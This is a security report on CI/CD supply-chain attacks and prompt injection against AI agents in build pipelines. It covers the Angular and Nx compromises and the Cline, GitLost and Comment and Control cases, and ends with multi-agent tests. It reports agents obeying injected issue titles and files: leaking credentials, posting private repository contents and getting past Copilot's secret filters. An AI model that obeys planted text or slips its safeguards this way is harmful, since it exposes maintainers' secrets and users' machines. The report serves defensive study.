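A signature is stronger evidence than a name, because forging it requires the bot's private key. The job still has to check every commit in the pull request. In Vincent's attack, Dependabot makes the newest commit, so a job that checked only that commit would find a valid signature and merge the stranger's earlier change too.

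Approvals are safest when they refer to a commit's identifier, which Git calculates from the commit's contents and history. Any change produces a new identifier, whereas a branch name points to the newest commit. GitHub Security Lab suggests letting maintainers approve with a label, because the label event records an identifier. But that identifier is for the newest commit at the time of labelling, which the contributor may have added while the maintainer was reading the previous one. BoostSecurity prefers GitHub's review feature, which records the commit the reviewer was viewing. Neither method covers files that the approved code downloads when it runs.

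A signed pull request that Dependabot opened and nobody altered can still bring in malicious code, because the package's publisher writes the code in the version Dependabot chooses. If an attacker takes over the package and releases a malicious version, Dependabot may propose it and the project's job may merge it, even though every check on the bot's identity worked correctly. One of GitHub's examples limits this risk by merging only minor fixes to a single named package.

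Waiting before adopting a new version also helps, because registries often remove malicious versions quickly. Dependabot used to propose new versions immediately, but zizmor's *Release Notes* mention a new default delay of three days, and zizmor's own default standard is seven. Kong's malicious image stayed on Docker Hub for nine days, longer than either delay.

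## Caches and tokens that carry influence from one job to the next

A project can check every contribution correctly and still release a stranger's code, because its jobs share files and can start one another. A job with few rights may save a file that a job with more rights later runs, or it may hold a token that can start the more powerful job. The more powerful job then acts on the file or request as if it came from the project itself.

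### Who can write to a build cache

Most builds need the same downloaded packages every time, so GitHub lets a job save them in a cache for later jobs to restore. The first job saves the files under a key, a label that usually includes a fingerprint of the project's list of dependencies. A later job computes the key from the same list and restores whatever files are saved under it. Because the fingerprint is computed from the list and not from the files, altered files can have a correct key.

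According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, jobs share caches by branch or tag, regardless of which workflow or job saved the files. A job searches its own branch's cache first and then the default branch's, so an entry on the default branch can reach jobs across the repository, including the one that publishes releases. That job uses the restored files in place of its own downloads and runs them with its own credentials. GitHub advises developers to treat restored files as untrusted input, but that is hard to do when the files are packages the job needs to run.

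A job saves to the cache with a credential separate from its job token. GitHub gave this credential to every run automatically, whatever permissions the workflow file declared. Making the job token read-only therefore stopped a job from changing the repository, but the job could still change the cache. In June 2026, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a cache restriction for jobs that outsiders can trigger.

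| What starts the job | Cache it uses first | Access before June 2026 | Access since |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pull request, under pull_request | The pull request's own | Read and write | Read and write |
| A pull request under pull_request_target, or a comment | The default branch's | Read and write | Read only |
| New code on the default branch, or a schedule | The default branch's | Read and write | Read and write |

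The combination in the second row was the dangerous one because an outsider's code could run there and save files that a trusted job would restore hours later. A rule like IPC Inspection would not have helped, because by the time the trusted job starts, nothing connects it to the outsider. IPC Inspection missed deferred requests on Android for the same reason.

### From a test workflow to Angular

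On December 10, 2025, the developers of Angular, Google's framework for building web applications, added a workflow to dev-infra, a repository of shared tools. The workflow only printed details of each pull request, but it ran under pull_request_target and pasted the branch name into a command, so an outsider could run code in it. The job token was read-only and the workflow used no secrets. Until 2024, many developers considered this arrangement safe, as did the security researcher adnanthekhan, who reported the flaw a day after it appeared and describes it in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*.

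The researcher used the test job to replace packages in dev-infra's cache. A recent change in how quickly GitHub deletes old cache entries had made this possible within a single run. Later, a scheduled job that updates Angular's dependencies started on time, using the maintainers' own workflow file, and restored the altered packages from the cache. That job held a personal access token for angular-robot, the team's bot account, and the researcher had the token by the next day.

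In Angular's main repository, angular-robot could change labels but not code. It could, however, change code in its own forks, from which it proposed updates for the maintainers to merge. The researcher did not test the remaining steps, because they would have altered Angular's main branch, and argued for them from the project's public automation code:

1. The attacker waits until maintainers approve one of the bot's updates, then changes it to fetch a malicious version of a standard action. Angular normally cancels approvals when a pull request changes, but it exempted this bot.
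2. A maintainer merges the update without noticing the new commit identifier.
3. The malicious action runs in the main repository's jobs and takes the private key of a GitHub App that has administrative rights there.
4. With that key, the attacker turns off the main branch's protection and adds code.

These steps depend on good timing and an inattentive maintainer, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the theft of the token. Google disabled the test workflow the day after the report. It later found the steps convincing enough to classify the report as a supply chain compromise of a flagship project, and paid $31,337.

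On May 11, 2026, an attacker used the same kind of hop in a real attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to the security company Rapid7, the attacker combined a pwn request with a poisoned cache. The attacker had not changed TanStack's release workflow, but when it ran, malicious code took the run's publishing credential from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. The damage spread the same day to Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Mandiant investigators later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

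### When one workflow may start another

Jobs also affect one another through the events they cause. Events caused with the job token normally start no new workflows, but GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists two exceptions. The first is a dispatch, an explicit request to start a workflow, which always works. The second applies when a job opens, updates or reopens a pull request. GitHub then creates the resulting pull_request runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them. Other changes to a pull request, such as a new label, start no workflows. The edition for GitHub's self-hosted server lists only the dispatch exception.

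The rule depends only on which credential caused the event, not on whose request led to it. It does not cover personal access tokens or tokens from a project's own GitHub App, which GitHub recommends to maintainers who want one workflow to start another. A maintainer who switches to one of these tokens to make an automation work may not realize that outsiders' requests can now reach another workflow.

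### Nx: from a pull request title to a publishing token

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. On August 21, 2025, its developers added a workflow that checked pull request titles. It ran under pull_request_target and pasted the title into a command. The consultancy Xebia noticed a label suggesting that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had generated the workflow. About six hours after the merge, someone pointed out the flaw on X, and the developers removed the workflow from the main branch the next afternoon.

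OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), which reproduces Nx's security advisory, explains that the developers were not more alarmed because they did not understand how the title check, which used no secrets, could expose any. Outsiders could also still trigger copies of the workflow on old branches, as at Kong.

According to Nx's post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), two other settings made the flaw much more serious. Nx's job tokens could write to the repository because GitHub's February 2023 switch to a read-only default applied only to new repositories. The release workflow also accepted dispatches so that developers could start it by hand.

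| Step | Credential in use | What the credential allowed |
|---|---|---|
| August 24: the attacker opens a pull request with a crafted title, probably against an old branch | The attacker's own account | Proposing a change |
| The title check runs part of the title as code | Nx's job token | Writing to unprotected branches and starting workflows |
| That code sets up a branch with an altered release script and dispatches the release workflow on it | Nx's job token | The same |
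| The release workflow runs the altered script, which sends out the npm token | Nx's npm token | Publishing Nx packages |
| August 26: the attacker publishes malicious versions | The stolen npm token | The same |

Branch protection kept Nx's job token from changing the main branch, and GitHub withheld the npm token from workflows in forks. Neither protection stopped the attack, because the release workflow ran on another branch of Nx's own repository after a valid request from Nx's own job. GitHub's rule on chained workflows did not apply because the request was a dispatch. The attacker's pull request appeared at 5:04 p.m., and by 5:11 someone had deleted the record of the release run.

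Authority laundering explains the attack up to the theft of the npm token. The attackers then used the token like any stolen credential, publishing malicious versions from outside Nx's build system. Those versions therefore lacked the signed provenance that Nx attached to its genuine releases, but npm installs packages even when they lack it. The malicious versions were available for about four hours. They searched users' machines for credentials, tried to get local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to help, and posted what they found in public repositories under the victims' accounts.

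Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. Nx's VS Code extension installed the newest release just to check the version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malicious code.

The developers reproduced the attack on August 27 and updated the outdated branches that afternoon. GitHub Security Lab also reported two release and website branches that still had the flawed workflow after the first fix. By then the harm was limited because publishing required a second factor.

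### Trivy: one stolen token and many releases

The Trivy case began with the theft described earlier, when hackerbot-claw took a personal access token from the scanner's build job in late February 2026. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced credentials. It later acknowledged in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that some old credentials had remained valid.

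Trivy's own advisory, available as GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), offers a more specific explanation. The team did not revoke all the credentials at once, and replacing them took a few days. The advisory suggests that an attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new secrets as the team created them. If so, replacing the secrets exposed the new ones to the attacker, much as at Kong.

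On March 19, the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which other projects use to run the Trivy scanner in their builds. The attacker also redirected all seven tags of a companion action, setup-trivy. Projects that fetched either action by one of those tags then ran credential-stealing code in their own jobs, where it could reach their secrets. The genuine scan ran afterwards, so the output looked normal.

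At about the same time, the attacker used aqua-bot, the project's service account, to tag a malicious commit as version 0.69.4. The tag started Trivy's release workflow, which built the program and sent it to the project's usual download sites. The malicious code was never on the main branch. GitHub would not have started the workflow if the attacker had pushed the tag with a job token, but that restriction does not apply to a service account's own token.

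The malicious release was available for about three hours and the altered trivy-action tags for about twelve. On March 22, the attacker used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious images on Docker Hub, and also made internal Aqua repositories public. Aqua found no sign that its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems, were affected.

Most projects that fetched the actions by exact commit were protected. The exceptions used a trivy-action commit from before April 9, 2025, which fetched setup-trivy by tag. Datadog Security Labs found that 71% of organizations never specify an exact commit for any action.

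Only one trivy-action tag, 0.35.0, survived, and it is unclear whether a defence protected it. The advisory credits immutable releases, a GitHub feature that locks a published version. Aqua also gives this explanation, but elsewhere in the same account it suggests that the attacker skipped the tag because it already pointed to the code used as the base for the malicious versions. The lock also hindered the cleanup, since GitHub treated the altered tags as immutable and the team could not recreate them under their old names.

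### How far the Trivy theft spread

Aqua attributes the March attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group, because the malware contained the group's name and resembled its earlier tools. Aqua notes that the name could be a false flag but considers the attribution plausible. The connection to hackerbot-claw is less certain because, although Aqua treats the events of February and March as one operation, stolen tokens can pass from one group to another. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, cites security experts who consider TeamPCP a loose collection of criminals from several groups, and reports that the group later offered to buy access from others.

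Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP* (2026) traces malicious code in five software ecosystems, released over five days in March, to a single stolen token and a misconfigured GitHub workflow. One of the affected packages had 95 million downloads a month. The individual links are harder to establish:

- LiteLLM connects applications to more than 100 AI models. TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. Krebs cites an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack collected secrets from more than 2,500 organizations.
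- Telnyx is a communications company with a Python package. The references in Trivy's advisory, as listed in Strobes' *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026), include notices from both Telnyx and LiteLLM. This ties the incidents together without showing which credential the attackers used for each.
- KICS is a scanner from the security company Checkmarx. TeamPCP also redirected the version tags of its action, which Aqua describes as a parallel compromise.

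Later attacks followed the same cycle. The group put malware into tools that developers use, took those developers' credentials, and used the stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more tools. In May, it claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories after a GitHub developer installed an infected extension.

*Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two alleged TeamPCP members with a combined 14 offences on August 26. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) puts the number of compromised organizations at more than 1,000, fewer than CloudSEK's figure for LiteLLM alone. The two counts probably use different definitions, since losing a secret does not always lead to a break-in.

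### Isolated caches

GitHub's read-only rule would have stopped the Angular chain before it reached the scheduled job, and should have stopped the TanStack attack at the same step. It isn't relevant to Nx or Trivy, where the published accounts don't describe any use of a cache. The rule also slows down some harmless jobs, unless maintainers set up a trusted job to fill the cache for them.

Trusted jobs can still write to the default branch's cache. A malicious package that runs in a job started when a maintainer adds code can alter cached files that a release job later restores. GitHub has since added a setting that can give a workflow or job read-only access to the cache, or no access. GitHub also recommends in its security guidance that release workflows avoid caches. This makes each release slower, but most projects publish far less often than they run tests.

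### Short-lived credentials

If a credential expires when its job ends, a thief can't use it later. Such credentials would have made a large difference at Trivy, where access gained in February led to malicious releases in March. They would also have forced the Nx attacker to publish on August 24 instead of August 26.

Nx has since replaced its npm token with trusted publishing, so it no longer stores a publishing secret. The registry instead accepts a release based on a short-lived token that identifies the workflow that sent it. But the attacker's script was running inside Nx's release workflow, so even with trusted publishing it might have obtained a valid publishing credential, unless the registry or the workflow also checked which branch was in use.

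The TanStack attack shows that the concern is practical. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the project had already adopted trusted publishing to remove long-lived tokens, and that every maintainer used two-factor login. The malicious packages had valid provenance because they came from TanStack's release workflow. This kind of provenance identifies the workflow that published a package, but does not show that an outsider's files had reached that workflow through the cache.

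### Separate release jobs

Nx already kept its publishing token in a separate release workflow. The separation failed because a less trusted job could start that workflow and choose which branch's script it ran. GitHub now lets administrators restrict who may start workflows, for example by allowing only maintainers to dispatch a release (GitHub, 2026). Such a rule would probably have blocked the request from Nx's title check. It might not have helped Trivy, since a project that relies on a service account for releases would probably have put that account on the list of those allowed to start them.

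At TanStack, the tests failed, so the release workflow's publishing step never ran. The security company Strobes points out that the malware published the packages during testing and cleanup. Tests therefore need to run in a separate job that cannot obtain the publishing credential, not just in an earlier step. The publishing job must also not run anything from the test job or a shared cache, or the malicious code will reach the credential there.

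Nx now requires a maintainer to approve each release with a second factor. npm has offered a similar option, staged publishing, since May 2026. According to GitHub, it holds a new version until someone approves it, even if the job that uploaded it had valid credentials. Staged publishing would have delayed the malicious versions of both Nx and TanStack, and a maintainer who had not planned a release would have had good reason to refuse them. Projects have to turn it on, and it covers only npm, so it would not have held back Trivy's releases on GitHub and Docker Hub.

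## AI models that handle public requests inside build pipelines

Moving a stranger's text into an environment variable keeps the shell from running it, but nothing similar protects a job that gives the text to a language model. The model has to read an issue to sort it, so any sentence in the issue may change what the model does next, including which commands it runs, even if the text cannot alter the commands in the workflow file.

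Projects use these agents to save maintainers time, since an agent can reply to a new report, label it or review a pull request without waiting for a person. If an agent has a shell, maintainers can work out the limits of what it could do by looking at its tools and credentials, but they cannot tell from the workflow file which of those things a particular issue will lead it to do.

### Public input, privileged access and a way to act

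The security company Snyk uses the term "toxic flow" for untrusted data that reaches an agent able to run code. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) applies the term to the Cline case below. An attack can also succeed when the agent can't run code. It requires that public text reach the model, that the agent have access the public lacks, and that the agent be able to use that access or publish what it finds. All three conditions are met when public text reaches an agent that can read private files and write public comments.

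| Agent | Text from the public | Access the public lacks | Way to act or publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's issue-triage agent | Issue title | A key for the AI model, and write access to the shared cache | A shell |
| The agent in Noma's GitLost test | Issue title and body | Read access to private repositories | Public comments |
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | A key for the AI model, and the job token | A shell and public comments |
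| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title, body and comments | A key for the AI model | Public comments |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | A hidden part of an issue | Four credentials, including a GitHub access token | A shell and new commits |
| ambient-code's reviewer | A file of project instructions | A credential for the AI model, and a job token that can write | Public comments |

An outsider gains much less if a project removes any one of these parts. A triage agent that holds no secrets and can only comment on public issues might post nonsense in the project's name, but it has nothing to leak. Maintainers can also process public text in one job and keep valuable credentials in another. Cline's maintainers did that, but the two jobs were still connected through a shared cache.

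### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that developers use from the command line or as an editor extension. The extension had passed 5 million installs by early 2026. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title became part of the agent's instructions. The agent could run shell commands and edit files on the build machine, but the job's token could only read the code and write to issues. The only secret the job held directly was the key for the AI model.

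Adnan Khan, who had reported the Angular flaw under the name adnanthekhan, found a way around those limits before the end of the month. Khan's *Clinejection* reports that, in tests on a copy of the repository, an issue title led the model to install a software package on every attempt. Installing the package ran a script before the model could inspect it. An attacker could then have used cache poisoning, as at Angular, to reach the nightly job that published test versions of Cline.

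The nightly job's credentials, meant for test versions, could also publish production versions to every user. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie a publishing token to the publisher, npm ties one to the package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for test and production versions. Cline's production release workflow required a maintainer's approval, but anyone who held the token could publish without running that workflow.

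Khan reported the problem privately to Cline on January 1, 2026, through GitHub and by email. Khan tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks but received no substantive reply. Khan published the findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had revoked every publishing token and had found no unauthorized release between December 21 and February 9. But it had deleted the wrong npm token. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company had checked npm's page for the organization's tokens, which listed none as active. The exposed token still worked but did not appear on that page.

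At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which carries the official advisory, the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. Cline says the attack did not affect its editor extensions.

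StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that a user account had published it by hand, without the signed provenance of earlier releases. Likhith says every earlier legitimate release had used trusted publishing, whereas the advisory says Cline switched to it after the attack. If Likhith is right, trusted publishing failed to protect Cline's users because npm still accepted the old token.

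The advisory rates the incident as low severity and notes that OpenClaw is legitimate software. Likhith considers it dangerous to install without consent because it keeps running in the background with access to the terminal and the whole disk. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions from before January 29, but it probably did not matter here, since the script fetched the newest version. Both assessments concern the software the attacker chose to install, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same release could have carried a program that stole credentials.

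### How the attacker got the token

The Hacker News (2026) states as fact that the attacker followed the route Khan had described, but SafeDep says nobody had publicly confirmed how the attacker took the token. Cline's postmortem describes the route as one an attacker could have used. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

Using a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury (2026) found in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that an account called glthub-actions, spelled with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", opened an issue in Cline's repository on January 28. The issue's title closely followed Khan's tests, although Khan's article did not appear until twelve days later. The account closed the issue about five minutes after opening it, then opened and closed several more over the next few days. Khan confirmed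 that the copy of the repository used for testing had been public, so anyone watching it could have learned the technique while Cline was ignoring the private report.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could steer an agent that had a shell | Cline's postmortem and Khan's tests on a copy | Confirmed |
| An outsider tried this on Cline's real repository | The archived issue of January 28 | Confirmed |
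| The agent followed the instruction | No published log | Inferred |
| Someone altered the cache | Nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3 failed in a way typical of Khan's own cache-poisoning tool | Inferred from good evidence |
| The attacker took the npm token from the nightly job | The job held the token, and someone later used it | Inferred |
| The unauthorized release used the token that Cline had failed to revoke | Cline's postmortem | Confirmed |

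Bargury attributes the whole sequence to glthub-actions with high confidence, but could not recover the script that the package was meant to fetch, so nobody outside has established what it did. Bargury dates the theft to the moment the issue appeared, 3:51 a.m. UTC on January 28, which seems too early. The nightly job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, so an attacker who used the cache would have had to wait until at least the following night. The published evidence also does not establish whether the person who took the token was the one who used it in February.

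The day before glthub-actions opened the Cline issue, it and MegaGame10418, the account that a Trivy maintainer linked to hackerbot-claw, both tested a New Relic repository. This is weak evidence that the two accounts belonged to the same person, because New Relic had set up the repository for such tests and Bargury saw three actors probing it.

If the inferred steps are right, the case resembles Nx in that the attack relied on authority laundering until the npm token was stolen, and on ordinary credential theft after that. Willison (2026) also describes the cache as the link between the triage job and the release job's secrets.

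### Counting the downloads

The widely repeated figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity and is plausible. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes an estimate by the security company Socket that the package had around 90,000 downloads a week. That averages about 4,300 every eight hours.

Some reports counted each download as a compromised machine, as grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* does in its headline. The number of affected machines was probably lower than 4,000, because a build server may download the same package many times a day and security scanners download packages without installing them, but no published count exists. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day,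 which confirms that the script ran on some machines.

### GitLost

In July 2026, security researchers at Noma Labs showed that an agent can leak private data without running an attacker's code or revealing a credential. They tested GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature launched that year. Maintainers describe a job in ordinary language, and an agent that uses Claude or Copilot carries it out. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the vulnerable workflow, in which the agent started when someone assigned an issue and then read the issue's title and body. The agent could post a comment in reply and read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

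Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack that began in a public repository, where the researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent read a file in a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. Noma describes the attacker as unauthenticated, although filing an issue requires a GitHub account. The attacker needed no role in the organization.

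GitHub would have had no reason to refuse either operation, because the organization had allowed the agent to read the private file and to comment in public. Whether Siu and colleagues' test detects the attack depends on who counts as the user. If the user is the stranger who filed the issue, the test detects a confused deputy attack, because the private file is outside the user's permissions but inside the agent's. If the user is the organization that set up the agent, the test does not detect the attack.

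GitHub had added safeguards against this kind of leak, but Levi kept varying the request until a small change of wording led the model to comply. The published evidence comes from Noma's own repositories, so it does not show how many organizations had an agent with these permissions.

Accounts of GitLost differ on who was at fault. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the workflow's configuration. An ordinary job token covers only one repository, so somebody must have given this agent wider access, but GitHub's safeguards also failed to stop the agent from misusing that access.

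The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw and that no fix in code was possible. An organization can prevent this particular leak by removing the agent's access to private repositories, though there may be no code fix for the model's tendency to follow instructions in text it reads. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) said on September 7 that no one had reported a confirmed attack outside research.

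Invariant Labs had demonstrated the same weakness in May 2025, when it used malicious GitHub issues to make a user's own AI assistant leak private repositories through GitHub's Model Context Protocol integration (BeyondMachines, 2025). The advice then was to give the assistant access only to the repositories it needed. That attack required the user to ask the assistant to look at the issues, whereas in GitLost an automation started the agent.

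### Comment and Control

The security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three widely used agents on April 15, 2026, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on two of them. Guan called the method "Comment and Control" because the instructions and the stolen credentials both travel through GitHub comments, titles and commits. Guan's account appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026).

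Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. It placed the pull request's title in the model's instructions and gave the agent access to all the job's environment variables, including credentials. Guan wrote a title that made the agent collect the credentials and publish them as a security finding. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100 and blocked the program the agent had used to read the credentials. It also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". A stranger could exploit the flaw only in some projects, because GitHub's ordinary trigger withholds secrets from pull requests from forks.

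Issues have no such protection. Gemini CLI Action, a Google tool, read an issue's title, body and comments, and Guan's team got it to post its own AI key in a public comment. Google paid the team $1,337. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said Google had added protective instructions to the model's prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Guan also expected the attack on Anthropic's tool to work again with a different payload, but had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

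GitHub's Copilot coding agent was better protected. GitHub filtered credentials out of the agent's shell, scanned its commits for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three protections. The filter did not remove credentials from other programs on the same machine, and the scanner did not recognize encoded credentials. The network restrictions had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent delivered its work, so the agent could send the credentials out in an ordinary commit.

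A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but GitHub's normal view hid the malicious part of the issue, which the agent still read. As with the approvals in the earlier section, the maintainer approved something different from what the agent acted on, though here nobody changed the text afterwards.

GitHub first closed the report, saying it could not reproduce the problem and that the issue was already known. Guan sent evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent such leaks. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the weakness a known architectural limitation.

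Guan argues that these agents need secrets and must read untrusted text to do their work. This conflict is real for some jobs, but Guan's recommendations show that projects can often reduce it. A review agent may not need a shell, and an agent that summarizes issues does not need a token that can change code. Guan recommends allowing only listed tools, since blocking individual programs leaves others that can reach the same credentials. Khan similarly recommended that Cline restrict its triage agent to reading files and a few necessary GitHub operations, keep caches out of release jobs, and publish test versions under separate names and credentials.

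### The reviewer that refused

hackerbot-claw's attempt on ambient-code is the best public evidence of a model resisting such an attack in a real pipeline. The project had an AI reviewer that read a file of project instructions before examining each pull request. The workflow fetched that file from the contributor's fork, so the attacker could replace the project's instructions with their own. As Sharma reports, the new file told the reviewer to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

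The reviewer, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the instructions and opened its review with a security warning. The attacker then disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines in a second pull request. The model detected these too, and its review recommended against merging. That review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

This was a harder test in one respect than a malicious issue, because Claude Code normally treats the instruction file as trusted. The model also explained the attack to the maintainers, which a failed permission check usually would not do, and recommended that future changes to the file require a maintainer's review.

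The workflow's settings let anyone start the reviewer and gave its job token permission to change the project's code. Anthropic's documentation warns against letting anyone start the agent, a setting Cline also used. The job logged a warning that it was skipping the usual permission check for hackerbot-claw, and then continued.

### What a refusal shows

The ambient-code result shows that a model can recognize some malicious instructions even when they arrive in a file it is supposed to trust. But in Khan's tests on the copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time. Differences between the models could explain this, but the requests also differed. The attacker in the ambient-code case asked for obvious vandalism and a false approval, while Khan's request looked like preparation for the assigned task, and the harmful script was in a package that the model never read.

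Two refusals are also weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that two in a row fail is (1 − *p*)². This is at least 5% for any *p* up to about 78%, so two refusals do not rule out a high success rate. A persistent attacker has a further advantage, because the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

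1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure, as Levi did with GitHub's safeguards, and a project may notice the failures and block the account.

A refusal also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. ambient-code's job token still allowed code changes after the model had declined to make them, and the model would have had to decide again on the next contributor's text. Maintainers can inspect a permission rule in advance and know which operations it will block, but testing a model on many examples does not guarantee what it will do with untested wording.

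Some attacks run before the model has a chance to refuse them. In June 2026, Google disclosed a flaw in Gemini CLI that let a malicious configuration file run code on a build machine before the tool had started its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agent. Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Researchers presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August, along with attacks on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*, nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation at that time.

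ambient-code did have a limit that did not depend on the model. The workflow allowed the reviewer to read pull requests, list issues and post comments, but not to edit files or commit changes. If the model had followed the attacker's instructions, these limits would have stopped it from changing the front page. They would not have stopped the false approval, because posting comments was part of the reviewer's job.

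## AI agents that instruct, recruit and start other agents

The limits on ambient-code's reviewer restricted what it could bring about because it worked alone. If an agent can ask other agents for help, a list of its own tools no longer shows everything it can bring about. For example, an agent that can only read mail can get money moved if a finance agent accepts its requests. The labelling bot's project had the same gap between permission and authority, but here the agents choose during the task which other agents to involve.

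### The invoice that became a payment

In a hypothetical invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, an outsider's email causes a finance sub-agent to make a payment when the original task was only to produce a read-only summary. Each party could have checked some things but not others.

| Party | What it could have checked | What it could not have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Whether to approve the payment, if the system had asked | The email and the handover, which the user never saw |
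| The company that set up the agents | In advance, whether an agent that reads outsiders' mail should be able to instruct one that pays | What a particular email would contain |
| The orchestrator | Whether a payment fits a request for a summary | Which of the instructions in its input it could safely follow, because all of them arrived as text |
| The finance sub-agent | Whether the payee and the amount were usual | Whether the user had asked for a payment |
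| The payment service | Whether the credential was valid and covered payments | Whether the request began in an email |

Only the orchestrator had both the user's request and the email, so only it could have noticed the mismatch. But it was also the only program that the outsider's text could influence directly. The sub-agent and the payment service were further from the email but didn't have the user's request. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which a check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model but has less information about the task.

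The user's request for a summary implied that the agents should change nothing, but this read-only limit was easy to lose because no program had turned it into a rule. Orchestrators routinely shorten and rewrite a task before passing part of it on, so a limit that nobody has written down separately can disappear even when the software works correctly. The permissions that services commonly use do not replace such a limit. Permission to send email, for instance, does not specify the task or the recipients.

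In this example, the two agents were already set up to work together, and the request passed between them as an ordinary message. Outside text can also gain authority among agents in other ways.

| Route | How the text gains authority | Evidence discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| A message between agents | An agent acts on a report or request from another agent that has read the text | Laboratory tests |
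| Discovery | An agent that has read the text finds a more privileged agent and asks for its help | A researcher's test of a commercial product |
| A new sub-agent | An agent under the text's influence starts another agent that has fewer restrictions | Flaws in released software, since fixed |
| Promotion to an instruction | Software presents the text to a sub-agent as if the user had written it | Laboratory tests of six coding agents |

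The attackers in all of these tests were researchers. In the Cline compromise, a related case from real use, an outsider tried to steer a single agent, not to make agents instruct each other.

### Reports that other agents trust

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents, with four OpenAI and Google models from 2024. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page that an attacker controlled. The page led the agents to a file containing a plainly malicious program, along with a false error report claiming that the file had to be run. In a typical run, the agent that opened the file passed the error to the orchestrator, which told a code-running agent to run the program.

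The researchers ran the attack 60 times for each combination of a model and a method of coordinating the agents. They reported average success rates across models of 45% to 64%, depending on the coordination method. Averaging the published rates for individual models gives about 49% to 77%, so the reported range may be too low. Older prompt-injection techniques succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same systems.

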